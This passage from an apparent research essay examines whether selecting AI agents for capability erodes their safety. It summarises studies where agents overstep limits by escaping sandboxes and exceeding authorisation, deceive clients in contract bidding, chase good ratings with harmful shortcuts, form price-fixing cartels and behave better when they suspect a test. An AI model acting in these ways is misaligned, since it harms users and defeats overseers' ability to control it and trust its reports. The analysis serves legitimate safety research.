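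A loss of 2.1 points in a single generation is easy to miss, particularly in a small population, where drift is larger. If nothing in the formula changes, the loss reaches 21 points after ten generations. The average agent would then be less friendly than about 98% of the founders, even though nobody selected against friendliness and the correlation was fairly weak.

The parents' own behaviour is a poor predictor of this change. Walsh gives an example in which the selected parents are 10 points above average on the scored trait and 5 points above average on another trait with a heritability of 0.3. The second trait could rise, fall or stay the same in the offspring. Multiplying 5 by 0.3 to predict a rise of 1.5 points doesn't work, because the parents' advantage may come from circumstances that offspring don't inherit. For example, some agents might take their tests on a day when all the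 software tools work. They would solve more problems and be more patient with users because nothing goes wrong, but their copies wouldn't inherit either advantage.

*Pleiotropy or linkage?* describes the two main causes of genetic correlations. One is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits, and the other is linkage, in which separate genes affect the traits but tend to be inherited together, for instance because they lie close to each other on a chromosome. An instruction to finish every task no matter what could be pleiotropic, since it might both raise an agent's score and make it ignore people's objections. Two unrelated lines in the same prompt are linked.

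*Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria* uses this difference to test which cause is at work in water fleas, which can reproduce with or without sex. Populations that have reproduced sexually more or less often in the past should respond differently if linkage causes a correlation, but not if pleiotropy does. A breeder of AIs could run a similar test by mixing lines from different agents' prompts. This would break up accidental combinations, but an instruction with two effects would still have both.

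### Temperament in large-brained guppies

The guppies bred for large brains also changed in temperament, which nobody had selected for. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size Reveals a Positive Genetic Correlation*, gave fish from the large-brained and small-brained lines three kinds of personality test. They identified the tanks only by number, so they didn't know which line they were watching.

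In one test, each of 72 fish spent 15 minutes alone in a round white arena. A frightened guppy swims fast and straight and keeps to the wall. The large-brained fish calmed down and began to explore sooner, and the large-brained females also spent more time in the exposed centre. In another test, the researchers confined fish in a small beaker under bright light for half an hour, and the large-brained ones produced less of the stress hormone cortisol. A third test offered the fish an unfamiliar food once a day for a week. The large-brained fish were slower to start eating, which Kotrschal and colleagues interpret as a sign of less flexible behaviour.

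The researchers had predicted that the fish would be bolder, because a fish that understands its surroundings better can safely take more risks. Using three pairs of lines also made chance a less likely explanation. But boldness is a different trait from friendliness, and results from fish are weak evidence about which traits go together in an AI.

### A market that charged for words

The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues comes closest to demonstrating correlated response in AI agents. Its twenty agents differed only in their system prompts. The researchers ran three versions of the market, ten times each. One fined agents for wrong answers, one charged them for every token they wrote, and the neutral one replaced agents at random.

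| | Fined for errors | Charged for tokens | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

In the version that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote the original 309 tokens a round paid 309 units and earned only 100, whether its answer was right or wrong, so it went bankrupt in its fifth round. Only an agent that wrote 100 tokens or fewer could survive indefinitely. The surviving prompts contained increasingly emphatic instructions to say nothing, such as "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". Where errors cost money, the surviving prompts told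 agents to work step by step and included "Double-check your calculations".

Accuracy collapsed because the model has to write out intermediate steps to multiply large numbers correctly, which is also why length and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82.

Hitchhiking can't easily explain the collapse. It could have contributed in any single run, since in eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every final agent descended from one founder. Anything else in that founder's prompt could have spread to the whole population if it survived the rewriting. But accuracy ended lower in all ten of those runs than in any of the ten runs with fines, and ten different winners are unlikely to have all carried the same harmful trait by chance.

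The neutral runs suggest that selection for brevity lowered accuracy by more than the fall from 37% to 10% implies. Accuracy rose in those runs, though the rise is statistically uncertain. If rewriting alone improves accuracy, selection also cancelled that gain, and the loss is closer to 57 points than 27. Rewriting might also shift values, because a language model might tend to make prompts kinder or harsher, so an experimenter needs a neutral control for friendliness as much as for intelligence.

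Selection for brevity clearly reduced accuracy, but the experiment didn't establish that selection for accuracy increases length. Agents fined for errors ended up writing more, but not significantly more than the neutral agents.

Pilgrim and colleagues remark that agents which save on costs and give useless answers resemble the selfish AIs that Hendrycks warns about, although none of them was pursuing its own interest. The resemblance is only in the result, since the agents never learned how the market paid and so couldn't have been scheming against it. The trait that collapsed was accuracy, which is an ability, and the experiment didn't measure whether any agent's willingness to help had changed. The researchers also chose two traits they already knew to be connected, and they used one model and one kind of task. They showed that selection can worsen an unscored trait in AI agents. To find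 out whether it would worsen friendliness, researchers would have to measure the correlation between friendliness and intelligence.

### Measuring the correlation in AI agents

Several research groups have compared the capability and safety of existing language models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Among 19 newer models, however, the correlation was +0.07.

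Correlations from so few models are unreliable. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, which looked like a strong trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

Even a precise figure of this kind could mislead a breeder, because it compares products of different companies. If one company trains for both capability and safety and another neglects both, the two will seem to go together, but a breeder could not infer from this what happens when they mutate copies of a single agent. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) is slightly more relevant because it compares models from the same company, using scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. In Google's Gemini family, capability gains of about 0.6 came with safety gains of 0.11 and 0.05. These differences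 in safety are small, and they also reflect whatever safety training each model received.

A high safety score can also reflect incompetence rather than refusal. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. The safest of 18 models on this test was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores in science. Its result may be partly due to failing at tasks it attempted. If a breeder used such a test to measure friendliness, agents that had only become more capable could appear to have become more malicious.

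The same 18 models ranked quite differently on different safety tests. Friendliness to humans is therefore probably several traits, and each may correlate differently with intelligence. Cooperation with other agents would need its own measurements.

A breeder could measure the right correlation directly by giving each agent the intelligence test and giving an exact copy of it a friendliness test on another occasion, so that luck on the day can't affect both results. In the worked case, with heritabilities of 0.5 and a genetic correlation of −0.3, the two scores would correlate at 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15. The breeder would need about 350 unrelated agents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak. A population of twenty is far too small, and members of one lineage resemble one another, so they add much less information than the same number of unrelated agents.

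### Correlations that selection changes

Having measured the correlation once, the breeder can't rely on it for long. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, recount an experiment in which Douglas Falconer bred mice for fast growth, one line on a rich diet and one on a poor diet. Growth on each diet counts as a separate trait. For the first four generations, the two lines gave nearly the same estimate of the genetic correlation, 0.67 and 0.65. From the fifth to the thirteenth, the estimates were 1.25 and −0.02. (A true correlation can't exceed 1, but an estimate worked out from responses to selection can.)

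To explain such results, Bohren and colleagues simulated nine generations of selection. Some genes in their model raised both traits, some raised one and lowered the other, and some affected only one. Selection for a trait makes the genes that help it more common. Once every individual has a gene, it no longer contributes to the differences between them, so the correlation comes to depend on the genes that still vary. In one case the two traits began uncorrelated, but selection for either one changed the other. The estimated correlation was about −0.25 when the researchers selected for one trait and +0.25 when they selected for the other.

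The same could happen with prompts. In an invented example, an instruction to check work and report failures raises an agent's score and its friendliness by 10 points each. An instruction never to stop until the task is done also raises the score by 10 points, but it lowers friendliness by 10 points because the agent starts working around people's restrictions. Half the founders have the checking instruction and a tenth have the persistence instruction, independently of each other. Selection favours the two instructions equally because they raise the score by the same amount.

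| Agents told to check | Agents told to persist | Average points added to score | Average points added to friendliness | Genetic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 6 | 4 | +0.47 |
| 75% | 25% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 14 | 4 | −0.47 |
| 99% | 92% | 19 | 1 | −0.77 |

Intelligence rises throughout, while friendliness rises at first, as the founders' correlation of +0.47 would lead the breeder to expect, and then falls below its starting level. Once most agents check their work, the remaining differences in score come mainly from persistence, so the top scorers are the less friendly agents.

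Bohren and colleagues concluded that predictions of correlated responses become inaccurate sooner than predictions for the selected trait itself. Anyone predicting correlated responses over many generations would have to re-estimate the correlation each generation.

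## Do AI agents lose safe behaviour as they improve?

The arithmetic market didn't measure how its agents treated people. Other researchers have let agents get better at useful work and then checked whether they still refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where an agent that improves itself also changes in unintended and undesirable ways. They studied changes to an agent's underlying model, memory, tools and workflow (the series of steps it follows).

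### Self-training

In Absolute-Zero training, a language model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and updates its weights according to the results. Shao and colleagues compared four models trained this way with their original versions and found that all four had become less safe. To see how this happened, they repeated the training on two of the smaller models for 200 steps and gave them 400 harmful requests after every ten steps. The share of safe responses gradually fell during training.

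Another agent learned to operate a computer by practising on its own recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

### Memories of success

The largest fall in refusals was in an agent whose weights never changed. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, and spent three rounds fixing problems from SWE-bench while writing down strategies that worked. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without its notes and 54.4% with the notes. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the notes, it neither refused nor succeeded.

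Memories can also teach an agent to chase good ratings. The researchers wrote 40 short histories of agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback each action had earned. They then gave seven models each history with a new request. A medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the memories. The figure measures how readily agents adopt a bad shortcut, but because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, it doesn't measure how often ordinary work would produce one.

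In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds. It behaved safely for the first 50, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A breeder who expects a slow decline could easily miss such a sudden change.

### Tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested agents' use of their own tools with 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and prompted the agent to write a tool, and careless use of that tool in the second could cause harm. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the most careful of six models rejected only 7.3% of them. These are serious weaknesses, but the experiments didn't compare the agents with earlier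 versions of themselves, so the agents may have been just as careless before.

In the workflow experiment, a system called AFlow searched through revisions of a coding agent's workflow for 20 rounds, and the researchers took the version with the best coding score. That version asked the model for three answers and combined them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the combining step tended to select the most complete answer. For one malware request, it selected a program that contacted the attacker's server over one that only printed a simulated message.

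Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies, mostly a sentence or two of extra instructions:

| Measure | Before the change | After it | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with notes: refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agents with rated histories: unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Revised workflow: refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Adopting outside software (Qwen3-235B): refusals | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |

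For the first two, the instructions told agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions. Telling the model to check outside software for danger before proceeding raised refusals almost tenfold, which suggests it could recognise much of the malicious code but hadn't been looking for it. The self-trained models needed retraining for safety, which raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

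### How much of this is selection?

Most of these agents had no rivals, so they changed through learning. Only AFlow selected among variants by their scores. Its combining step tends to choose complete answers, which could plausibly both raise coding scores and make malicious code more harmful, so this tendency looks like a correlated response. But this was one search with one winner, and chance could have contributed.

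Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, come closest to replicating the memory results. They gave seven models memories of only harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing simulated household chores, then tested them with harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose for every model on all three tests. On one web test, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

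Long prompts can impair a model whatever they contain, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the memories and 38% with the extra instructions, close to its original 37%, so the content of the memories mattered. Most of the individual failures they examined came from memories of how to get things done, which encouraged the agent to act where it would otherwise have refused.

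Some of the apparent loss of safety came from a gain in ability. In 18% to 39% of the household failures, depending on the model, the memories had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed at. A breeder should therefore count refusals separately from completed harm.

Adding memories of refusals kept the success rate of harmful requests down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. This would lower their position in an intelligence ranking, so selection could remove the memories that keep an agent safe.

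Further training may also erode refusals whether or not the agent improves. Shao and colleagues saw safety fall even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, and they suspect that safety training is shallow enough for later changes to wear it away. If they are right, a model that trained for just as long without improving would lose its refusals too.

An experiment that varied learning and selection independently could separate these explanations:

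| | Copy agents at random | Copy the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite copies without feedback | Drift and any bias in the rewriting | The same, plus selection |
| Let agents learn from feedback | The same, plus learning | Learning and selection together |

Pilgrim and colleagues ran both versions in the top row but didn't measure safety. Zhao and colleagues' agents are closest to the bottom left, since nothing ranked or removed them. AFlow and the Darwin Gödel Machine belong in the bottom right, where a fall in refusals could come from either cause. The difference between the two columns would show the effect of selection. For agents whose weights change, the experiment would also need a copy trained for just as long on harmless data that doesn't raise its score. Each version would have to run several times from different founders to rule out hitchhiking.

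### Winning over an audience

Competition could do more damage than solitary learning if deception helps agents win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred and discarded the other, so selection acted on the messages and training passed on the traits of the winners.

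The trained models usually beat their untrained versions by a few percentage points. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Meanwhile, GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of bad conduct. These are the rates for the training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments:

| Share of messages containing | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
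|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour (social media) | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The most striking increase was 188.6%, for disinformation from Qwen, which rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Most of the other changes were much smaller in absolute terms.

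Deception and success didn't always go together. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more deceptive but won only 50.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's pitches. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. The models still gained support, and misrepresentation and populism rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So the effect of competition also depends on what the audience rewards.

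El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so we can't tell how much of the damage any further training would have caused. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show this, as random copying did in the arithmetic market.

### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its true abilities, costs and deadlines, and a simulated client chose between two bidders using only what they said. An auditor with access to the private descriptions counted false claims. After a session, the agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions.

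Even when nobody had mentioned deception, the six models tested made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision and in 90% to 98% afterwards. The experiment therefore can't show deception emerging among honest agents, but it does show deception becoming more frequent. GPT-5 made false claims in 64% of its turns before revision and 78% afterwards, and its share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%.

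Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because each agent revised its instructions only once, there was no population, and nobody tested whether a few honest bidders could spread among deceptive ones.

It is also unclear how well honest agents would do. When the researchers told agents to favour honest strategies in their revisions, Gemini won every contract, and only about 40% of its turns contained a false claim. But it made more separate false claims per session than agents without this guidance, about 5.3 against 3.7 by the auditor's count. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but the measure counts deceptive claims, so these agents were not very honest. Deliberately deceptive strategies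 transferred better to nine new scenarios. Qwen won all nine with a deceptive strategy and six with an honesty-guided one.

These agents knew they were competing and could plan to deceive, unlike the agents in the arithmetic market. Gemini chose deception in its private reflections in 80% of turns. Selecting agents by intelligence would create the same incentive to deceive if the ranking test rewarded winning negotiations and nobody checked the agents' claims.

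### Safety and capability in released models

Developers have released many generations of increasingly capable models, but comparing them has not clearly shown what happens to values as intelligence rises. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. They argued that these benchmarks largely measure capability itself, so developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. Newer comparisons, such as PropensityBench, found weak or unstable correlations.

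The laboratories' own assessments from 2026 mostly show improvement in alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, which the company had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and the more capable Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. OpenAI ran a similar test of whether models exceed their authorisation when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did.

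Other results are mixed. Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 but less well aligned than its more capable recent models. Mythos 5, however, was slightly less well aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 escaped the sandbox about half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it slightly worse than one of its Opus models in a broader audit of behaviour.

Outside testers have also found an apparent decline. NeuronFeed reports that in Andon Labs' business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the older Opus 4.8. Even if the two models were equally inclined to fix prices, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in ten with so few runs.

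### Why releases are not a clean test

Developers consider more than capability when choosing models. Anthropic says it fixes or removes training environments that reward misaligned behaviour and keeps expanding its alignment training. OpenAI designed its test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it was already paying attention to this kind of misconduct. The sharp falls show that a particular kind of misconduct can become rarer as capability rises, but not what would have happened if the developers had rewarded only capability, as a breeder with an intelligence ranking would.

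Models may also behave better because they recognise tests. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI also lists test awareness as a limitation of its Astra results. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, its rates could fall just as they would if its disposition had improved.

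A model can also become more dangerous without any change in its dispositions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes it as the company's best-aligned model so far and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares it to a skilled mountain guide, who gets hired for more dangerous climbs. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that the model misbehaved rarely but very capably. Astra got a perfect score on OpenAI's test, yet it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

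Expected harm depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much damage it does each time. The fall from 39% to 3.1% makes misconduct about 13 times rarer. If each incident did 20 times as much damage, expected harm would still rise by about half.

Developers could save copies of a model at intervals while training it only to succeed at tasks, then measure each copy's behaviour before any further safety training. This would be a cleaner test than any comparison of finished products. Shao and colleagues ran a small version of this test on the Absolute-Zero models, measuring them every ten steps, and found that safety declined.

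## Do evolving agents become more cooperative as they become more intelligent?

An agent that stops refusing harmful requests has become less friendly to humans, but it may treat other agents no worse than before. Researchers usually measure cooperation between agents with social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). Informing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, but if both inform, both serve longer than if both stayed silent.

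In the snowdrift game, snow blocks the road in front of two drivers. Each prefers that the other dig, but if one refuses, the other does better to dig alone than to stay stuck.

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, had simulated brains evolve while playing one of these games. One player's payoff in a round was:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
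|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| The player defects, the other cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| The player cooperates, the other defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always scores 1 more than cooperating, so cooperation should die out. In the snowdrift game, each player does better by doing the opposite of the other, so some cooperation survives. Suppose *k* of 50 players cooperate and each plays every other player once. A cooperator scores 5(*k* − 1) + 2(50 − *k*) and a defector scores 8*k* + (49 − *k*). The two scores are equal when *k* is 11.5, so cooperation should settle at 23%.

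Players who meet repeatedly can use contingent strategies, whose moves depend on what the other player has done. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

### Fifty small brains

Each of the 50 players was a small neural network that took in both players' payoffs from the previous round and output a probability of cooperating. Between input and output, it could have up to ten neurons for calculation and ten for memory. McNally and colleagues used the number of these neurons as a proxy for intelligence, much as biologists use brain measurements to compare species. A network with none of these neurons could only cooperate every time or defect every time.

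In each generation, every network played a repeated game against every other. A network's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty that depended on its number of neurons. Networks reproduced in proportion to their fitness, and mutation changed their connections and added or removed neurons. The researchers ran each game ten times, for 50,000 generations each time, for a total of 50 million networks.

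This set-up did not reward intelligence directly, so extra neurons spread only if they increased an agent's payoff by more than the penalty for having them. That differs from selecting agents by ranking their intelligence, unless the ranking test consists of playing against other agents, as in the Darwin–Wallace distribution.

The researchers measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and neuron count, which appears in the selection term of Price's equation. This selection was strongest while cooperation was rising above its one-shot level, which meant rising from zero in the prisoner's dilemma and being just above 23% in the snowdrift game.

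Intelligent strategies also strengthened selection for intelligence, because complex opponents are harder to outwit. In the snowdrift game, the more networks behaved like tit-for-tat, the stronger selection for intelligence was (a correlation of 0.20). In the prisoner's dilemma, this correlation was 0.55 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but −0.09 when fewer were. At those low levels of cooperation, the arms race in intelligence was driven instead by "mean" contingent strategies, which responded to their opponents but behaved most like networks that always defect.

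### Reciprocators and false cooperators

Among the strategies that evolved was the false cooperator, which cooperates at first and then switches to defection. The payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma show when this works. These are a strategy's total earnings over ten rounds if nobody makes a mistake:

| | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against a false cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
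| Always-cooperate | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 60 | 23 |
| False cooperator | 69 | 29 | 24 |

A false cooperator does well only against players that don't retaliate. Both reciprocity and exploitation therefore depend on memory and on predicting how an opponent will respond. An agent that can tell which opponents will retaliate has a reason to cooperate with them and an opportunity to cheat the rest.

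The table also helps explain why cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Among reciprocators, an unconditional cooperator earns the same 60 points as they do but avoids the penalty for neurons, so unconditional cooperators spread. Once they make up more than about 78% of a population that otherwise plays tit-for-tat, a rare false cooperator earns more than 60 points on average and can invade. Cooperation then collapses until contingent strategies restore it.

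### Did intelligence raise cooperation?

In the prisoner's dilemma, more intelligent populations cooperated less on average, with a rank correlation of −0.23. In the snowdrift game, there was almost no correlation (+0.0089). In both games, more intelligent populations reached higher peaks of cooperation, and their levels of cooperation varied more.

The correlation in the snowdrift game is practically zero, accounting for less than 0.01% of the variation in ranks, though McNally and colleagues describe the result as a slight increase. The correlation passes a significance test because the simulations run for so many generations, and neighbouring generations are far from independent.

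A forum post, *Intelligence as a bad*, argues that even the correlation's positive sign is misleading. A rank correlation ignores the size of differences, so many tiny increases can outweigh a few large falls. Suppose six populations of increasing intelligence cooperate 90%, 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54% of the time. The rank correlation is +0.14, although a straight line fitted to the points falls by almost 5 percentage points per step. According to the post, the original paper's graph shows average cooperation falling in both games, which would mean that intelligence benefits the agent that has it and harms everyone else.

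The statistical criticism is right, but the comparison with pollution fits only one of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperative move lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5, so less cooperation lowers the total payoff. In the snowdrift game, one digger and one idle driver together earn 2 + 8 = 10, as much as two diggers, so drivers who took turns digging would cooperate only half the time and lose nothing. Commenters on the post also pointed out that the model leaves out inventions and discoveries, which are the main way intelligence has benefited society.

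The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence on cooperation in either game, because the level of cooperation also affected how strongly selection favoured intelligence.

### When thinking has a price

In another family of models, agents can act on intuition or give up some of their payoff to deliberate. Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, simulated 100 agents playing prisoner's dilemmas. With probability *p* a game repeats indefinitely, and otherwise the players meet only once. Only agents that deliberate can tell which kind of game they are in, and deliberating lowers their payoff by an amount that varies randomly between 0 and 1. Intuitive agents act the same way in both kinds.

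Selection favoured only two kinds of agent. When repeated games were rare, the winners always defected and never deliberated. When repeated games were common enough, the winners cooperated by intuition and deliberated to find opportunities to defect. Cooperating is already such an agent's best move in a repeated game, so deliberation helps it only in a one-shot game, where defecting saves the cost of cooperating, *c*. Deliberation is therefore worth *c*(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the share of games that are repeated. With *c* = 1 and 60% of games repeated, deliberation is worthwhile up to a cost of 0.4. Mosleh and Rand cite a meta-analysis of experiments on people that found a similar pattern, with deliberation reducing cooperation where defecting gave the highest payoff and supporting it where cooperating could be to a person's advantage.

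Cooperation also depends on who meets whom. When agents played only a few neighbours and copied successful ones, cooperators formed clusters and mostly met each other. Intuitive cooperation then evolved even when repeated games were rarer, and agents deliberated less. When the number of neighbours was below cooperation's benefit-to-cost ratio (4 in the simulations), selection favoured cooperation even if no games were repeated. Mosleh and Rand found nearly the same effect in four types of network. A breeder could arrange such neighbourhoods, and ranking groups instead of individuals would also reward agents that help their partners.

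These results depend on how the penalty for thinking is distributed in the model. Under some other distributions, evolution can produce agents that defect by intuition and use deliberation to cooperate in repeated games.

### Language models that reason before they choose

Language models offer a more direct test, because developers sell versions with and without explicit reasoning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested four pairs of models on several one-shot games, with 100 trials per game for each model. In their public goods game, four players each decide whether to contribute to a common fund, which is doubled and split equally, so a player gets back only half of its own contribution.

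| Cooperation without → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek, V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so reasoning can't explain the whole gap between them. But Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself work through the public goods game in 15 steps, and its cooperation dropped from 96% to 33%. Thinking made only a small difference to Claude's cooperation. Reasoning therefore often leads a model to defect, but training can apparently prevent most of this effect.

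The researchers then had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on. Someone selecting agents by their earnings within a mixed group would therefore copy o1, even though groups with more copies of o1 earn less.

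Newer models defect in one-shot games even without explicit reasoning. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. Five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, and less often in the public goods game. The researchers speculate that the newer models defect because developers now train even non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models. The instruction to maximise points probably contributed too.

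### When the future matters

A one-shot game tests whether an agent has a friendly disposition, while a repeated game tests whether it can see that cooperation is in its interest. Tewolde and colleagues compared the two by adding arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. These included repeating the game, letting players delegate their decision to a mediator, and using a contract under which players paid each other according to their moves.

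They also simulated selection. All six models began with equal shares of a population, and over 1,000 steps the models that earned more gained a larger share. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
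| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The same kind of selection eliminated the remaining cooperators in one-shot games and produced almost complete cooperation under the other rules. No model adapted its behaviour to the new population and there were no mutations, so these changes came only from selection among six existing models. A reputation system, in which partners changed every round but could see each other's records, worked much less well, with payoffs of at most 0.32 before any selection.

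Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the length of the game instead. They ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments, most with 24 players, including language models and ten classic programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat. After each of five phases, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them. The researchers told the models the chance that a match would end after each round.

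Whether cooperating or defecting scores more against tit-for-tat depends on the chance that the match ends after each round. A player gets 5 points for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, and a match lasts at most 30 rounds. If the chance of ending is 10%, a player that cooperates can expect about 29 points and one that always defects about 14. If it is 75%, the cooperator can expect 4 points and the defector 5.3.

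| Share of cooperative moves | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (older) | 63% | 47% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (newer) | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | 81% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4o mini (newer) | 88% | 87% | 96% |

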